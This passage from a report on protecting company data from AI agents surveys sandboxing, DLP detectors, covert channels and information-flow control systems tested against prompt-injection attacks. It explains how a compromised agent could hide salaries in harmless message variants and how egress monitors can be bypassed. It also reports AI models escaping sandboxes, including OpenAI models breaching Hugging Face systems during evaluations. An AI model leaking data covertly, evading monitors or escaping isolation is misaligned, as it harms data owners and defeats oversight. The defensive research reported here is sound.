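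Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injection itself. A stored web page or an uploaded letter can still contain hidden instructions, and the model may follow them. OpenAI calls prompt injection a challenging research problem, and it can block a network request much more reliably than it can recognise a malicious sentence. So the setting protects secrets better than it protects accuracy. A hidden instruction in the client's letter could no longer make ChatGPT send the salaries to the client through the browser, but it could still make ChatGPT understate the cost of the work.

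Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because it blocks the route by which data could leave without relying on an AI system to judge what is dangerous. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attacker. OpenAI says data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

### What isolation costs and saves

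The best-known figure on the benefits of sandboxing comes from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, where the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84% because the agent could work freely within its limits. The figure concerns convenience, but it has some bearing on security because users had been approving about 93% of requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. It does not show how many leaks the sandbox prevented, and it comes from the company that makes the product.

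NVIDIA's guidance must also deal with this fatigue, because it requires fresh approval each time an agent needs to break an isolation rule. It rejects the common shortcut of letting an agent repeat an action that a user has approved once. To keep requests manageable, it recommends narrow allow-lists for routine connections and company-wide prohibitions that individual users cannot override.

Anthropic also describes problems caused by stronger isolation. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Companies' security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of the agent's activity afterwards, but admits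 this is not the same as live monitoring.

Sandboxing can also lower an agent's measured performance, though it is debatable whether that is a drawback. *Arctic-SWE* cites an experiment by Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that asks agents to fix faults in real software. Cursor restricted network access to sources of code packages and removed each project's earlier history. One model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Many of the fixes are publicly available, so the agents had probably been looking up answers. Because Cursor made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much of the drop came from the network restriction. In ordinary work, looking up a published fix is sensible, and a firm that blocks it gives up a useful way to solve problems.

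### Agents that got out during tests

All of this depends on the isolation holding. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the part that failed was the gateway it built itself. Anthropic has also seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task.

The most serious case a developer has described happened in July 2026. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, during cybersecurity evaluations, its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Citing OpenAI's technical report, Axios adds in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents also accessed other outside environments, including one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs.

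OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability, so the case is a poor guide to how often an office agent would try the same thing. It is better evidence about the isolation, which was supposed to contain such models. OpenAI also had some warning of the escape. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

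## Data-loss prevention: inspecting what is sent

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software searches data in use or in transit for sensitive material, then blocks the transfer, masks the sensitive parts or alerts somebody. An egress gateway does not inspect content, so it cannot distinguish an email containing the cost report from one containing the whole salary table.

### Four ways to recognise sensitive data

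The simplest method is a pattern, a rule that describes the shape of a value, such as the sixteen digits of a payment card. Some rules add a checksum, a calculation that every valid card number satisfies and most random numbers do not. Patterns are fast but work only on values with a regular shape. In tests for *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), pattern rules typically took 0.2 milliseconds and found 800 of the 900 personal values in 100 documents. All 100 they missed were names of people given as references, which were not on any list the rules could consult. Three designs that used a trained model found all 900 values but typically took 13 to 38 milliseconds. In the consulting firm, a pattern could find the analysts' bank account numbers but could not tell a salary from other sums of money, which have the same shape.

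The second method compares outgoing text with documents the firm knows are sensitive. The software hashes each short run of words in the client file and stores the hashes. It then hashes outgoing text in the same way and counts the matches, so it can find a copied paragraph inside a long email. For a table, it can hash individual entries, such as salaries.

Sensitivity labels let software control what is sent without examining the content. An employee or a program marks a file "Confidential", and a rule stops anyone from sending files with that mark outside the firm. This works only if files are marked correctly, and a report that an agent has just written has no label unless software works one out from its sources, as information-flow control does.

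The fourth method is a trained classifier, a model that has learned from examples to recognise sensitive content by its context. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes one at the payments company PayPal. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) point out in the paper that whether a date or number is sensitive can depend on the words around it. PayPal combines the classifier with pattern rules and runs both on its own systems, so inspecting the data does not send it to another company.

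Commercial products vary widely even on easy targets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares four detectors on 1,773 real documents. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, and Google's product found 93%. Amazon's found 77%, and Microsoft's Azure cloud product found 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven types of sensitive information the researchers marked by hand.

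### Inspecting prompts, tool calls, results and outputs

A firm can inspect data at four points around an agent. Inspecting the prompt controls what reaches the model's provider. For uses that involve sensitive data, PayPal inspects prompts in the gateway that carries its requests to outside models. Depending on the policy, the gateway blocks the request, masks the sensitive values, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the model's answer. If the inspection cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request. Masking can prevent the model from doing its task. For example, it cannot apply an age limit if the date of birth is masked. Sasidharan and colleagues say that the system reduces exposure but cannot guarantee that no sensitive value gets out.

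The consulting firm could replace the analysts' names with substitutes, because the model does not need the real names. Substitute salaries would give the wrong total, unless the model only wrote the formula and a program inside the firm added up the real salaries.

Data-loss prevention can check a tool call's arguments, such as the text and attachments of an email, before the harness runs the call. It can also check the tool result before the model reads it, and could remove columns of the salary table that the report does not need. Checking the final output, which the user sees, is too late if the agent has already emailed the data through a tool.

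Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, measured how well detection works at each of several points, using 80 of their 485 simulated tasks, in which several agents cooperated. For values with a fixed format, such as identification and account numbers, a detector that combined patterns with name-recognition models found these shares:

| Place of inspection | Share of formatted values found |
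|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 85.3% |
| Final output | 73.7% |
| Tool results | 71.6% |
| Data written to memory | 40.5% |
| Tool calls | 39.2% |

Detection was worst in tool calls, which an agent uses to send email, likely because a tool call puts a value alone in a field, with no surrounding sentence to show what it is. These figures are from before the detector was tuned. Adding one rule for local phone numbers raised the share of those numbers it found from 19.6% to 99.3%, so a firm can gain a lot by testing a detector on its own data.

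A detector that finds every salary still has to decide what to do with it, and the right decision depends on the recipient. The compliance department's agent must not see the salaries, but the payroll system needs them. On the other 405 tasks, Ogundoyin and Ikram compared a system that masked everything it detected with one that first checked whether the recipient was allowed to have the value:

| Method | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures preserved |
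|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 96.7% | – |
| Mask everything detected | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Check the recipient first | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient had almost no effect on leaks but let nearly all the legitimate information through. Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% happened because the detector missed the value. The system could identify the recipient only for messages between agents and reads from shared memory, and it applied a general rule everywhere else.

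### The Copilot label fault

Microsoft applies DLP rules at several points around Copilot, its AI assistant for office software. According to a Microsoft notice, the rules can block a prompt that contains sensitive information, prevent an outside web search, and exclude labelled files and emails from the material Copilot uses. They can also exclude emails from outside the organisation, which would keep a hidden instruction in an opponent's email away from the model.

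On 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault in the label check. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Draft folders, which DLP policies should have prevented. The fault did not affect inboxes, but a sent message often includes the earlier messages in the thread. Microsoft blamed an error in its code. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February.

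Microsoft maintained that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, as Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. According to a statement to the BBC quoted by GMX, the users had written the emails themselves. This makes the fault less serious than a leak to strangers, but the organisations had also set a rule that Copilot should not process these emails at all, even for users allowed to read them. A label protects a file only if every program that opens the file checks the label, and here the check failed for two folders.

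### Why summaries and translations escape detection

An agent rarely copies its sources word for word. If the salary table gives an analyst's pay as €96,000, the agent might write that she earns "nearly a hundred thousand a year". A reader learns roughly what she earns, but the sentence contains no digits for a pattern to match and no entry from the table. A German translation of a confidential letter shares almost no sequences of words with the original, so its hashes do not match either.

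*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives a formula for a more tolerant comparison:

overlap = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the shorter text

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. It can detect a fragment, such as a password or an email address, after the model has discarded the surrounding text. It fails when the model has rewritten or translated everything, so the researchers also compare meaning. Plagiarism software has the same weakness. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that text-matching systems such as Turnitin often miss machine-paraphrased passages, and miss more as the share of changed words grows.

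Before tuning, Ogundoyin and Ikram's patterns and name-recognition models found 85.0% of values such as names and addresses, but only 36.0% of information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as an internal note or a patient's complaint. The consulting firm's opinion of its own case against the client would belong to the second group.

Language models do better because they can judge meaning. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic texts in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of the personal details written out in full and 2% of those in shortened form, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the shortened ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. For the most sensitive categories, which include health and criminal records, Presidio found 7%, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Both language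 models missed about a quarter of these details, though newer models may do better.

Presidio's score ranges from 97% on Social Security numbers in English-language documents to 7% on sensitive categories in 25 languages. A detector's accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless it comes with the languages and types of data tested.

Using a language model as the detector adds cost and introduces other errors. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested one on 60 selected cases. It found 39 of 40 disclosures and raised no false alarms on the 20 harmless cases, but the sample is too small to predict performance in use. El Yagoubi and colleagues calibrated a small language model, only in English, to detect paraphrased leaks. It missed 7.4% of them and flagged fewer than 5% of harmless texts. Almost all office messages are harmless, so even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a great many alerts.

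### Most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a firm sends 100,000 messages, of which 100 contain something sensitive. Its detector catches 95% of the sensitive messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore finds 95 of the 100 sensitive messages, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999. The firm receives 1,094 alerts, and fewer than 9% of them are right. The cause is the rarity of sensitive messages, known as the base rate, and a different false-alarm rate changes the result much more than better detection does:

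| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Catches 100%, 1% false alarms | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| Catches 95%, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that detectors with high benchmark scores can still flag a great deal of harmless traffic, so it compares detectors at a setting where each raises a false alarm on 0.1% of a collection of chatbot conversations. Specialised text makes the problem worse. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), only about 25% of the passages that Presidio flagged in tutoring transcripts were personal data, because it mistook mathematical notation for identifiers. Cost reports might cause similar errors, since they also consist largely of numbers.

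In the example, a firm that blocks every flagged message would stop 999 legitimate ones. If it only sends alerts, somebody has to read more than a thousand to find the 95 real leaks, and by then the data has gone. Many firms appear to choose alerts. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) reports an October survey of 433 IT and security professionals. Among those who had experienced data loss, only 16% said that DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left the organisation. According to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, just over a third of incidents came to light after the data had left.

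IT Brew describes the 16% as a share of all reported detections, which is broader than the Alliance's own wording. Asking about the most significant incident probably makes DLP look worse than it is, because a transfer that the software stops at once rarely becomes a firm's worst data loss. The Alliance also produced the survey with Jazz, which sells a DLP product and advertises it as the replacement for "broken" rule-based systems. Still, the finding is consistent with the arithmetic, and the Alliance says false alarms and business pressure limit how strictly firms enforce their rules. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their organisation had sent to generative AI tools.

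### Products that infer the user's purpose

Some vendors say their software can reduce false alarms by working out why data is being transferred. Jazz says its product interprets context and intent and delivers investigated answers instead of alerts. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes a similar product, Bedrock Data's Agent DLP.

According to Bedrock Data, its Agent DLP product infers the business purpose of the user's request and compares it with the agent's actions throughout the session. Security staff write the policies in ordinary language. The product can connect directly to a programming agent, to a gateway in front of the models or to the system that runs the agents. If the agent's behaviour puts sensitive data at risk, Agent DLP alerts the security team, masks the data or blocks the action. The company says this approach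 catches a series of permitted actions that together expose sensitive data. For example, if a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis are combined over several steps, the product can mask one of them.

This would address a weakness of inspecting messages one at a time. In the consulting firm, the software might recognise that an email to the lawyer fits the task and that an email to an address in the client's letter does not. However, the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so there is no evidence yet that the software works better than a classifier. Inferring a purpose also takes judgement, and specialists disagree about whether a model should make such security decisions. Even a correct inference would not show whether a partner had approved this version of the report.

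### How much an ordinary message can hide

A compromised agent can also send data in messages that contain nothing sensitive, by choosing between harmless versions of a message according to a code the recipient knows. Computer scientists call this a covert channel, and no inspection can close it completely.

The amount of data it can carry has an upper limit. Suppose an agent may send n messages and the recipient can distinguish M versions of each one. There are then Mⁿ possible sequences of messages, so the choice of one sequence can carry at most

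log₂(Mⁿ) = n × log₂ M bits,

where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An email with four free choices, such as "Dear" or "Hello" at the start, has 2⁴ = 16 versions and can carry 4 bits. Five such emails can carry 20 bits, which is enough to give any salary up to about €1 million to the nearest euro. A hidden instruction in the client's letter could specify the code, and the opponent could read the result if the lawyer forwarded the emails during the dispute.

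This is an upper limit on what an agent can convey, and a real agent might use the code badly or refuse to use it. Inspection lowers the limit only if it reduces the number of versions or messages that can get through. M also has to count differences in anything else the recipient can observe, such as the time of sending and whether a message arrives at all. An agent that can only choose whether to send one fixed message can still convey one bit.

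A size limit reduces M, but ordinary text can vary in so many ways that M stays large. If each character can take 64 values, it carries up to 6 bits, so a 1,000-character message can carry up to 6,000 bits, enough for 300 salaries at 20 bits each. The limit would stop the agent from sending the whole client file, but it would not protect a single password.

Fixed formats are much stricter. If the firm's agent could only fill in a project total in thousands of euros, from 0 to 999, there would be 1,000 possible messages, each carrying at most 10 bits. However, a hidden instruction could make the agent enter an analyst's salary as the total, revealing it to the nearest thousand euros. The format limits how much data an attacker gets, but the attacker can still choose the most valuable part.

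### Re-encoding and the egress monitor

Re-encoding rewrites each message so that different versions come out the same. If software always changes "Hello" to "Dear", an agent can't hide information in its choice between the two greetings. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that re-encodes an agent's text, images and sound.

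The system passes outgoing text through ten stages. The first removes invisible characters, replaces non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones, and puts data fields in a standard order. Later stages block known credentials, look for encoded blocks of data, standardise spacing and punctuation, and replace synonyms with a single chosen word. The last stages control the timing and number of messages. The system also estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry and counts them against an allowance for its destination, which refills at a set rate. Once a destination has used up its allowance, the system delays or cancels suspicious messages.

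Metere built 15 working methods of hiding data and a decoder for each. In the main text test, a program hid random secrets with each method in 20 trials, and the decoder tried to recover them after the message had passed through the system. Metere measured how much of the hidden data survived as mutual information, the number of bits of information that the recovered data gives about the hidden data. It is zero if the decoder does no better than guessing.

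| Hiding place in text | Reduction with default settings | Reduction with all stages enforcing |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, choice of synonym, encoded blocks | 0% | 100% |

By default, only the stages that should not damage legitimate messages make changes. The others only record what they find, so they flagged every trial in the second row but let the secrets through. Metere advises firms to observe their normal traffic before letting these stages make changes, since they could otherwise alter a table or cancel a legitimate attachment.

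An agent can also hide data in the intervals between messages. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of this channel open. Sending messages at a fixed pace closed it, but it also delays them.

The simplest way to hide secrets in an image is to store them in tiny differences of colour. The system reduces each colour channel from 256 levels to 64, which removes the lowest two bits of each value and is barely visible. Metere acknowledges that an attacker who moves to the third-lowest bit could recover everything. Overall brightness is harder to control, because making every image equally bright would ruin them. The system rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which still allows three bits per image. Images and sound from an approved source can carry a digital signature that exempts them from alteration, so an attacker who controls that source can get data through.

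Of the 15 methods, 14 carried no data once the system was fully switched on, and the brightness method stayed within its calculated limit. This is good evidence that the defence works against these methods, but Metere, who works for the vendor Enclawed, designed both the attacks and the defence. An attacker could hide data in word choices that the synonym list does not include. One optional stage has a language model rephrase the whole message, which should destroy more of these choices, but Metere left it out of the measurements because its results vary and it needs a live model. The model could also follow instructions hidden in the text it rephrases.

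The rewriting stages are meant to preserve what a message says, so they do not remove a secret that the agent states in ordinary words. A separate stage searches for sensitive values that the system marked when they came in. It could find an analyst's €96,000 salary if the agent copied it into the report, but it would miss the €5,800 for her 100 hours because that figure does not appear in the salary table.

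## Information-flow control: tracking what an output was made from

Information-flow control (IFC) can catch the €5,800 that data-loss prevention misses, because it tracks a text's sources instead of checking its contents. When the agent reads the salary table, software attaches a machine-readable label showing who may read the data or how trustworthy it is, then applies that label to everything the agent makes from the table. The €5,800 inherits the table's restrictions, and so does a German translation or a phrase such as "nearly a hundred thousand a year".

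### Labels and how they combine

The theory dates from 1976, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging labels in a lattice, a set of labels with an order and a rule for combining any two of them. If A ⊑ B in this order, data labeled A may flow to a place labeled B. The combining rule, called the join and written A ⊔ B, gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both A and B. In the smallest useful lattice, public ⊑ secret, and public ⊔ secret = secret.

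The consulting firm needs more detailed labels, because "secret" does not specify who may read something. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a lattice in which each label is a set of permitted readers. A label with fewer readers is stricter. The join of two labels is their intersection, because only a person who may read both sources may read something made from both.

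Suppose the client file is open to the analyst who gave the agent its task, her manager and the lawyer, while the salary table is open only to the analyst and the manager. A draft that uses both has the label

{analyst, manager, lawyer} ∩ {analyst, manager} = {analyst, manager},

so the lawyer may not receive it, even if only one figure in it comes from the salary table. Some labels have no order between them. A memo for the manager and the lawyer is neither stricter nor less strict than the salary table, and a text that draws on both is for the manager alone.

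Two models from the research organisation MITRE supply the rules for using such labels. The model that Bell and La Padula published in 1973 protects secrecy by keeping sensitive data away from destinations without the necessary clearance. Biba's model of 1977 protects integrity by preventing untrustworthy data from influencing anything that requires trustworthy data. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, combine the two in one condition for a flow from a source s to a destination d:

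C(s) ⊑ C(d) and I(d) ⊑ I(s)

C is the confidentiality label and I is the integrity label, where a higher I means more trustworthy data. In the firm, the first half stops the draft from going to the lawyer. The second half stops the client's untrusted letter from determining who receives an email. When an agent combines sources, the result is as secret as the most secret source and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one.

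In an ordinary program, software can track which values went into a sum. A language model mixes everything in its input, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a particular sentence. Costa and colleagues therefore label each output with the join of the labels of everything in the model's input. Once the salary table is in the conversation, even a message asking the lawyer for her postal address is labeled {analyst, manager}. They mention a less strict method, which looks for the part of the input that influenced an answer and then regenerates the answer from that part alone.

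### FIDES: hiding data from the model that plans

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, tries to keep strict labels out of the conversation. It builds on a proposal that Willison made in 2023, to divide the work between a model that can use tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. In the consulting firm, FIDES would work like this:

1. The planner, the model that chooses the steps, receives the analyst's request, which counts as trusted. It asks to open the client's letters. The tool returns each letter with a label marking it as untrusted and listing its permitted readers.
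2. Because this label is stricter than the conversation's, FIDES stores the letter in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. An instruction hidden in the letter does not reach the planner.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have the quarantined model answer a question about it, such as whether the client disputes the number of hours. The planner sets the form of the answer, for example yes or no, and the software prevents any other output. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label records both the letter's restrictions and the form.
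4. If the planner needs the answer to choose its next step, it can open the variable, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label. A policy may still permit later actions when the answer was only yes or no, because the author of the letter could then influence the plan by one bit at most.
5. Before each tool call with consequences, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. For an email, the decision to send it must come from trusted data, and every recipient must be a permitted reader of the text.

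FIDES would block the agent from sending the draft to the lawyer because she is not a permitted reader. The secrecy check alone would not stop a hidden instruction from making the agent send an email, but it would limit the email to data the recipient may read.

A firm can require a trusted recipient but let the message text draw on untrusted sources, so that the report can quote the client's letters. The letters can then affect what the report contains. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. A letter could similarly make the model understate the hours.

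FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what its decisions reveal. If the agent writes to the lawyer only when a salary exceeds €90,000, she can learn something about the salary just from receiving a message. Noninterference, a stronger property, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because, in practice, an agent that had read something secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects.

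FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging). Each task was paired with the attacks for its setting. With GPT-4o as the model, and excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none against FIDES with them.

This result depends partly on how they assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, and a firm would not have such a list of its attackers' methods. They also did not test the restricted answers of step 3, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but the tests give little evidence of how often a firm would get them right.

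### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, starts from the same division between two models. According to Girrens and Wang, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model interprets untrusted text while the program runs. The privileged model never sees the values the program handles, so a letter cannot change the program's steps. Each value carries tags that record where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy on these tags.

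For the cost report, the program would open the file, have the quarantined model extract the hours, multiply them by the pay rates, write the report and call the email tool. The email tool's policy would stop the program because the lawyer's address is not among the report's permitted recipients. Policies for individual tools can set conditions that a comparison of two labels cannot, such as requiring a payment account to come from a particular source. The protection then depends on somebody writing each policy correctly.

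It also depends on the tracking, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in CaMeL's. One of them goes back to an example from the 1970s. Adapted to the firm, it looks like this:

```
flag = True
send = True
if salary > 90000: flag = False
if flag: send = False
if send: email("hello")
```

If the salary is above €90,000, the third line changes `flag`, and CaMeL marks `flag` as secret. The program then skips the change to `send`, which keeps its original value and its public label, so the email goes out. If the salary is lower, `send` becomes false and no email goes out. The recipient can tell the two cases apart by whether an email arrives, even though the message is empty. CaMeL misses this leak because it labels a variable only when the program assigns to it, and the program skipped the assignment to `send`.

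The second gap is outside CaMeL's tracked program. When a program fails, ordinary code starts another attempt, and whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on a secret. One such yes-or-no answer reveals little, but with enough repetitions an attacker could recover the whole secret. The privileged model never reads the letters, so an attacker cannot directly dictate the program and would have difficulty exploiting the first gap with an ordinary hidden instruction. Still, both gaps show that tracking can fail where its designers did not expect data to flow.

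Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. LLMbda blocks changes to public data inside a branch that depends on a secret. Their machine-checked proof establishes noninterference for every program in the language, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The proof assumes that someone has labelled the data sources correctly and placed checks at the tools. It also treats the tools as part of the program, but a real agent's tools are outside it.

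The Randori agent first tries its program in a simulated environment, where errors reveal nothing about the real data, and only then runs it on the real data. Randori's developers compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31, while CaMeL completed 34 with the checks off and 18 with them on.

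The margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so the results do not distinguish Randori from CaMeL without checks, but the drop when CaMeL's checks are on is probably real. However, Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and many of the CaMeL runs with checks under attack did not finish. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much the checks reduce CaMeL's performance than of which design is better.

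Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Garby and colleagues point out that about two thirds of the task-attack pairs were easy to resist because the attack needed a tool that would never appear in the program for that task. An agent that plans before it reads anything resists those attacks without labels.

### Agents that remember earlier tasks

If the agent stores the salaries in its memory, their label has to last beyond the task to protect them the next day. Girrens and Wang's SPA saves each result with its label and a short description. When a later task begins, the planner sees only the descriptions, which an earlier planner wrote without seeing the data. The planner can request a stored value by reference, and the value comes back with its original label. An instruction that got into memory from a client's letter would therefore not reach the next planner, and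 salaries saved in March would still have the salary table's label in April.

SPA also checks the whole plan, including both branches of every condition, before running any of it. A value created inside a branch cannot be used outside it, which prevents the trick with `flag` and `send`. If a plan fails the check, SPA abandons the task without asking the planner for another attempt, so nobody can learn anything by repeated trial.

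Girrens and Wang tested memory by rewriting AgentDojo's tasks as conversations of two to five requests in which later requests need earlier results. With the label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs of the rewritten tasks and in none of the 949 runs of the original tasks. When a later request needed an earlier result that was available, the agent retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with the checks and 95.4% without them.

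The checks added little security, however. Without them, attacks succeeded in 0.3% of the runs with memory and 0.4% of the original runs, because planning in advance already stopped nearly all attacks. The attacks were also a poor test of memory. The success rate rose only to 0.6% when the planner could read the stored values directly, and Girrens and Wang say their attack barely tests the danger of an instruction that waits for a later task. They used one small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

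### Labels that become too strict

Each new source can only make a label stricter. Suppose the agent adds an expert's opinion that only the manager and the lawyer may read. The draft's label becomes {analyst, manager} ∩ {manager, lawyer} = {manager}, and the analyst who asked for the report may no longer read it. If the agent then added a source open only to the personnel department, nobody could read the draft. Researchers call this label creep. Integrity labels have the same problem, since one untrusted letter makes everything the agent produces after reading it untrusted.

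The table shows how much work this can stop. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed in tests when nobody attacked them. The first two rows are averages over the four AgentDojo settings.

| Agent | Test | Model | Label checks off | Label checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 61% | 50% |
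| CaMeL, Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo, banking only | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% |
| SPA, Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% |
| SPA, Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo with memory | GPT-5.4 nano | 63% | 35% |

The rows are not a ranking of the systems, because the models and test conditions differ. FIDES loses the least with checks on, because its variables keep untrusted text away from the planner. GPT-4o had trouble using the variables, which explains much of the gap between FIDES and the ordinary agent without checks. When both agents ran with checks, FIDES completed a share of tasks 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1, a stronger OpenAI model. Newer models may further narrow the gap between FIDES and the unchecked agent.

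A better model does not help when the task itself conflicts with the rule. In tests, SPA's checks stopped about 53% of runs on the original tasks, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Paying an invoice has this problem because the amount and account number come from someone else's document. Similarly, many of FIDES's failures in banking were on tasks where the user told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

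Girrens and Wang suggest three ways to recover some of the lost work: labels for individual fields, different requirements for different arguments of a tool call, and a limited power to mark data as trusted after an explicit check. The firm could label each column of its time sheets separately, so that the lawyer could still see the hours even if the comments beside them are confidential. Marking untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement, and Randori depends on it. Its planner may decide, before it has seen any outside data, that a particular value will count as trusted. With one model, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with this permission and 30 without it. With another model, it completed 31 with the permission and 26 without it.

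### A limit common to all these systems?

Both successful attacks on Randori were on a task in which the user told the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues note that the CaMeL tests had reported the same case and that similar cases remain for FIDES and for TACIT, a system that tracks permissions in the programming language Scala. They argue that finding the same few cases in four independent systems suggests a limit of information-flow defences in general.

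Some of these cases reflect a weakness in AgentDojo's scoring, not a leak. The benchmark counts certain attacks as successful if particular words appear in the answer, so an agent that quotes a hotel review word for word can fail without obeying any injected instruction. This accounts for TACIT's only failure, CaMeL's other failure, and one of the two that Costa and colleagues discount for FIDES.

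The payment file is a real attack, but label checks can stop it. Randori blocked it when run without endorsement, and no banking attacks succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. In SPA's tests on the original tasks, four attacks succeeded without label checks, all on a banking task in which the user tells the agent to follow a file's instructions. The checks stopped all four. In each system, however, the agent could not follow a genuine file either.

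A genuine payment file and an altered one come from the same place, so they have the same label. A rule based only on labels must treat them the same way, so the agent pays both or neither. Results from four systems agree, but this adds little to the argument because all four used the same benchmark.

Better information about the source can move the limit. If the supplier signs its invoices, the software can give a signed file a different label from one that anyone could have edited. The software can also check payees against an approved list, like the one in Kodathala's gateway, without understanding the file. Neither measure helps against a supplier who sends a dishonest invoice, which a human clerk might also pay.

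### Labels that stay too low

The opposite failure, which security specialists call aggregation, occurs when harmless facts combine into a sensitive one. If the office calendar, travel bookings and visitor list are each open to all staff, an agent that reads all three might work out that the firm is negotiating a merger. The join of three labels that each permit all staff also permits all staff, so the agent may tell any employee.

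A join cannot account for sensitivity that comes from combining sources, because no single source has a label that reflects it. The join is the least strict label that covers all the sources, so if each source may go to a certain place, a text made from all of them may go there too. In symbols, if A ⊑ L and B ⊑ L, then A ⊔ B ⊑ L.

Repeated releases can have the same effect. Say the firm tells the lawyer that a team of four cost €24,000 in salaries in March and, after one colleague joins, that the team of five cost €32,000 in April. If nobody else's pay changed, the newcomer earns €8,000 a month, or €96,000 a year. Somebody may have reasonably approved each total, since neither reveals an individual's pay on its own.

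The firm can write rules about combinations, for example that nobody outside may receive totals for two versions of the same team. Costa and colleagues note that a system like theirs could keep the whole labelled history of a conversation and check such rules against it. This works only if someone anticipates the dangerous combination and the history covers every agent and task that might send part of it. SPA's stored labels would not be enough, because SPA combines them by the same rule.

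### Declassification: deciding to loosen a label

The firm wants to send the lawyer a cost report, so somebody has to change the report's label from {analyst, manager} to {analyst, manager, lawyer}. This is declassification, an authorised decision to let more people receive the data. Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands grouped declassification policies by what they release, who decides, and where in the system and when the release happens.

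| Question | A rule for the cost report | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
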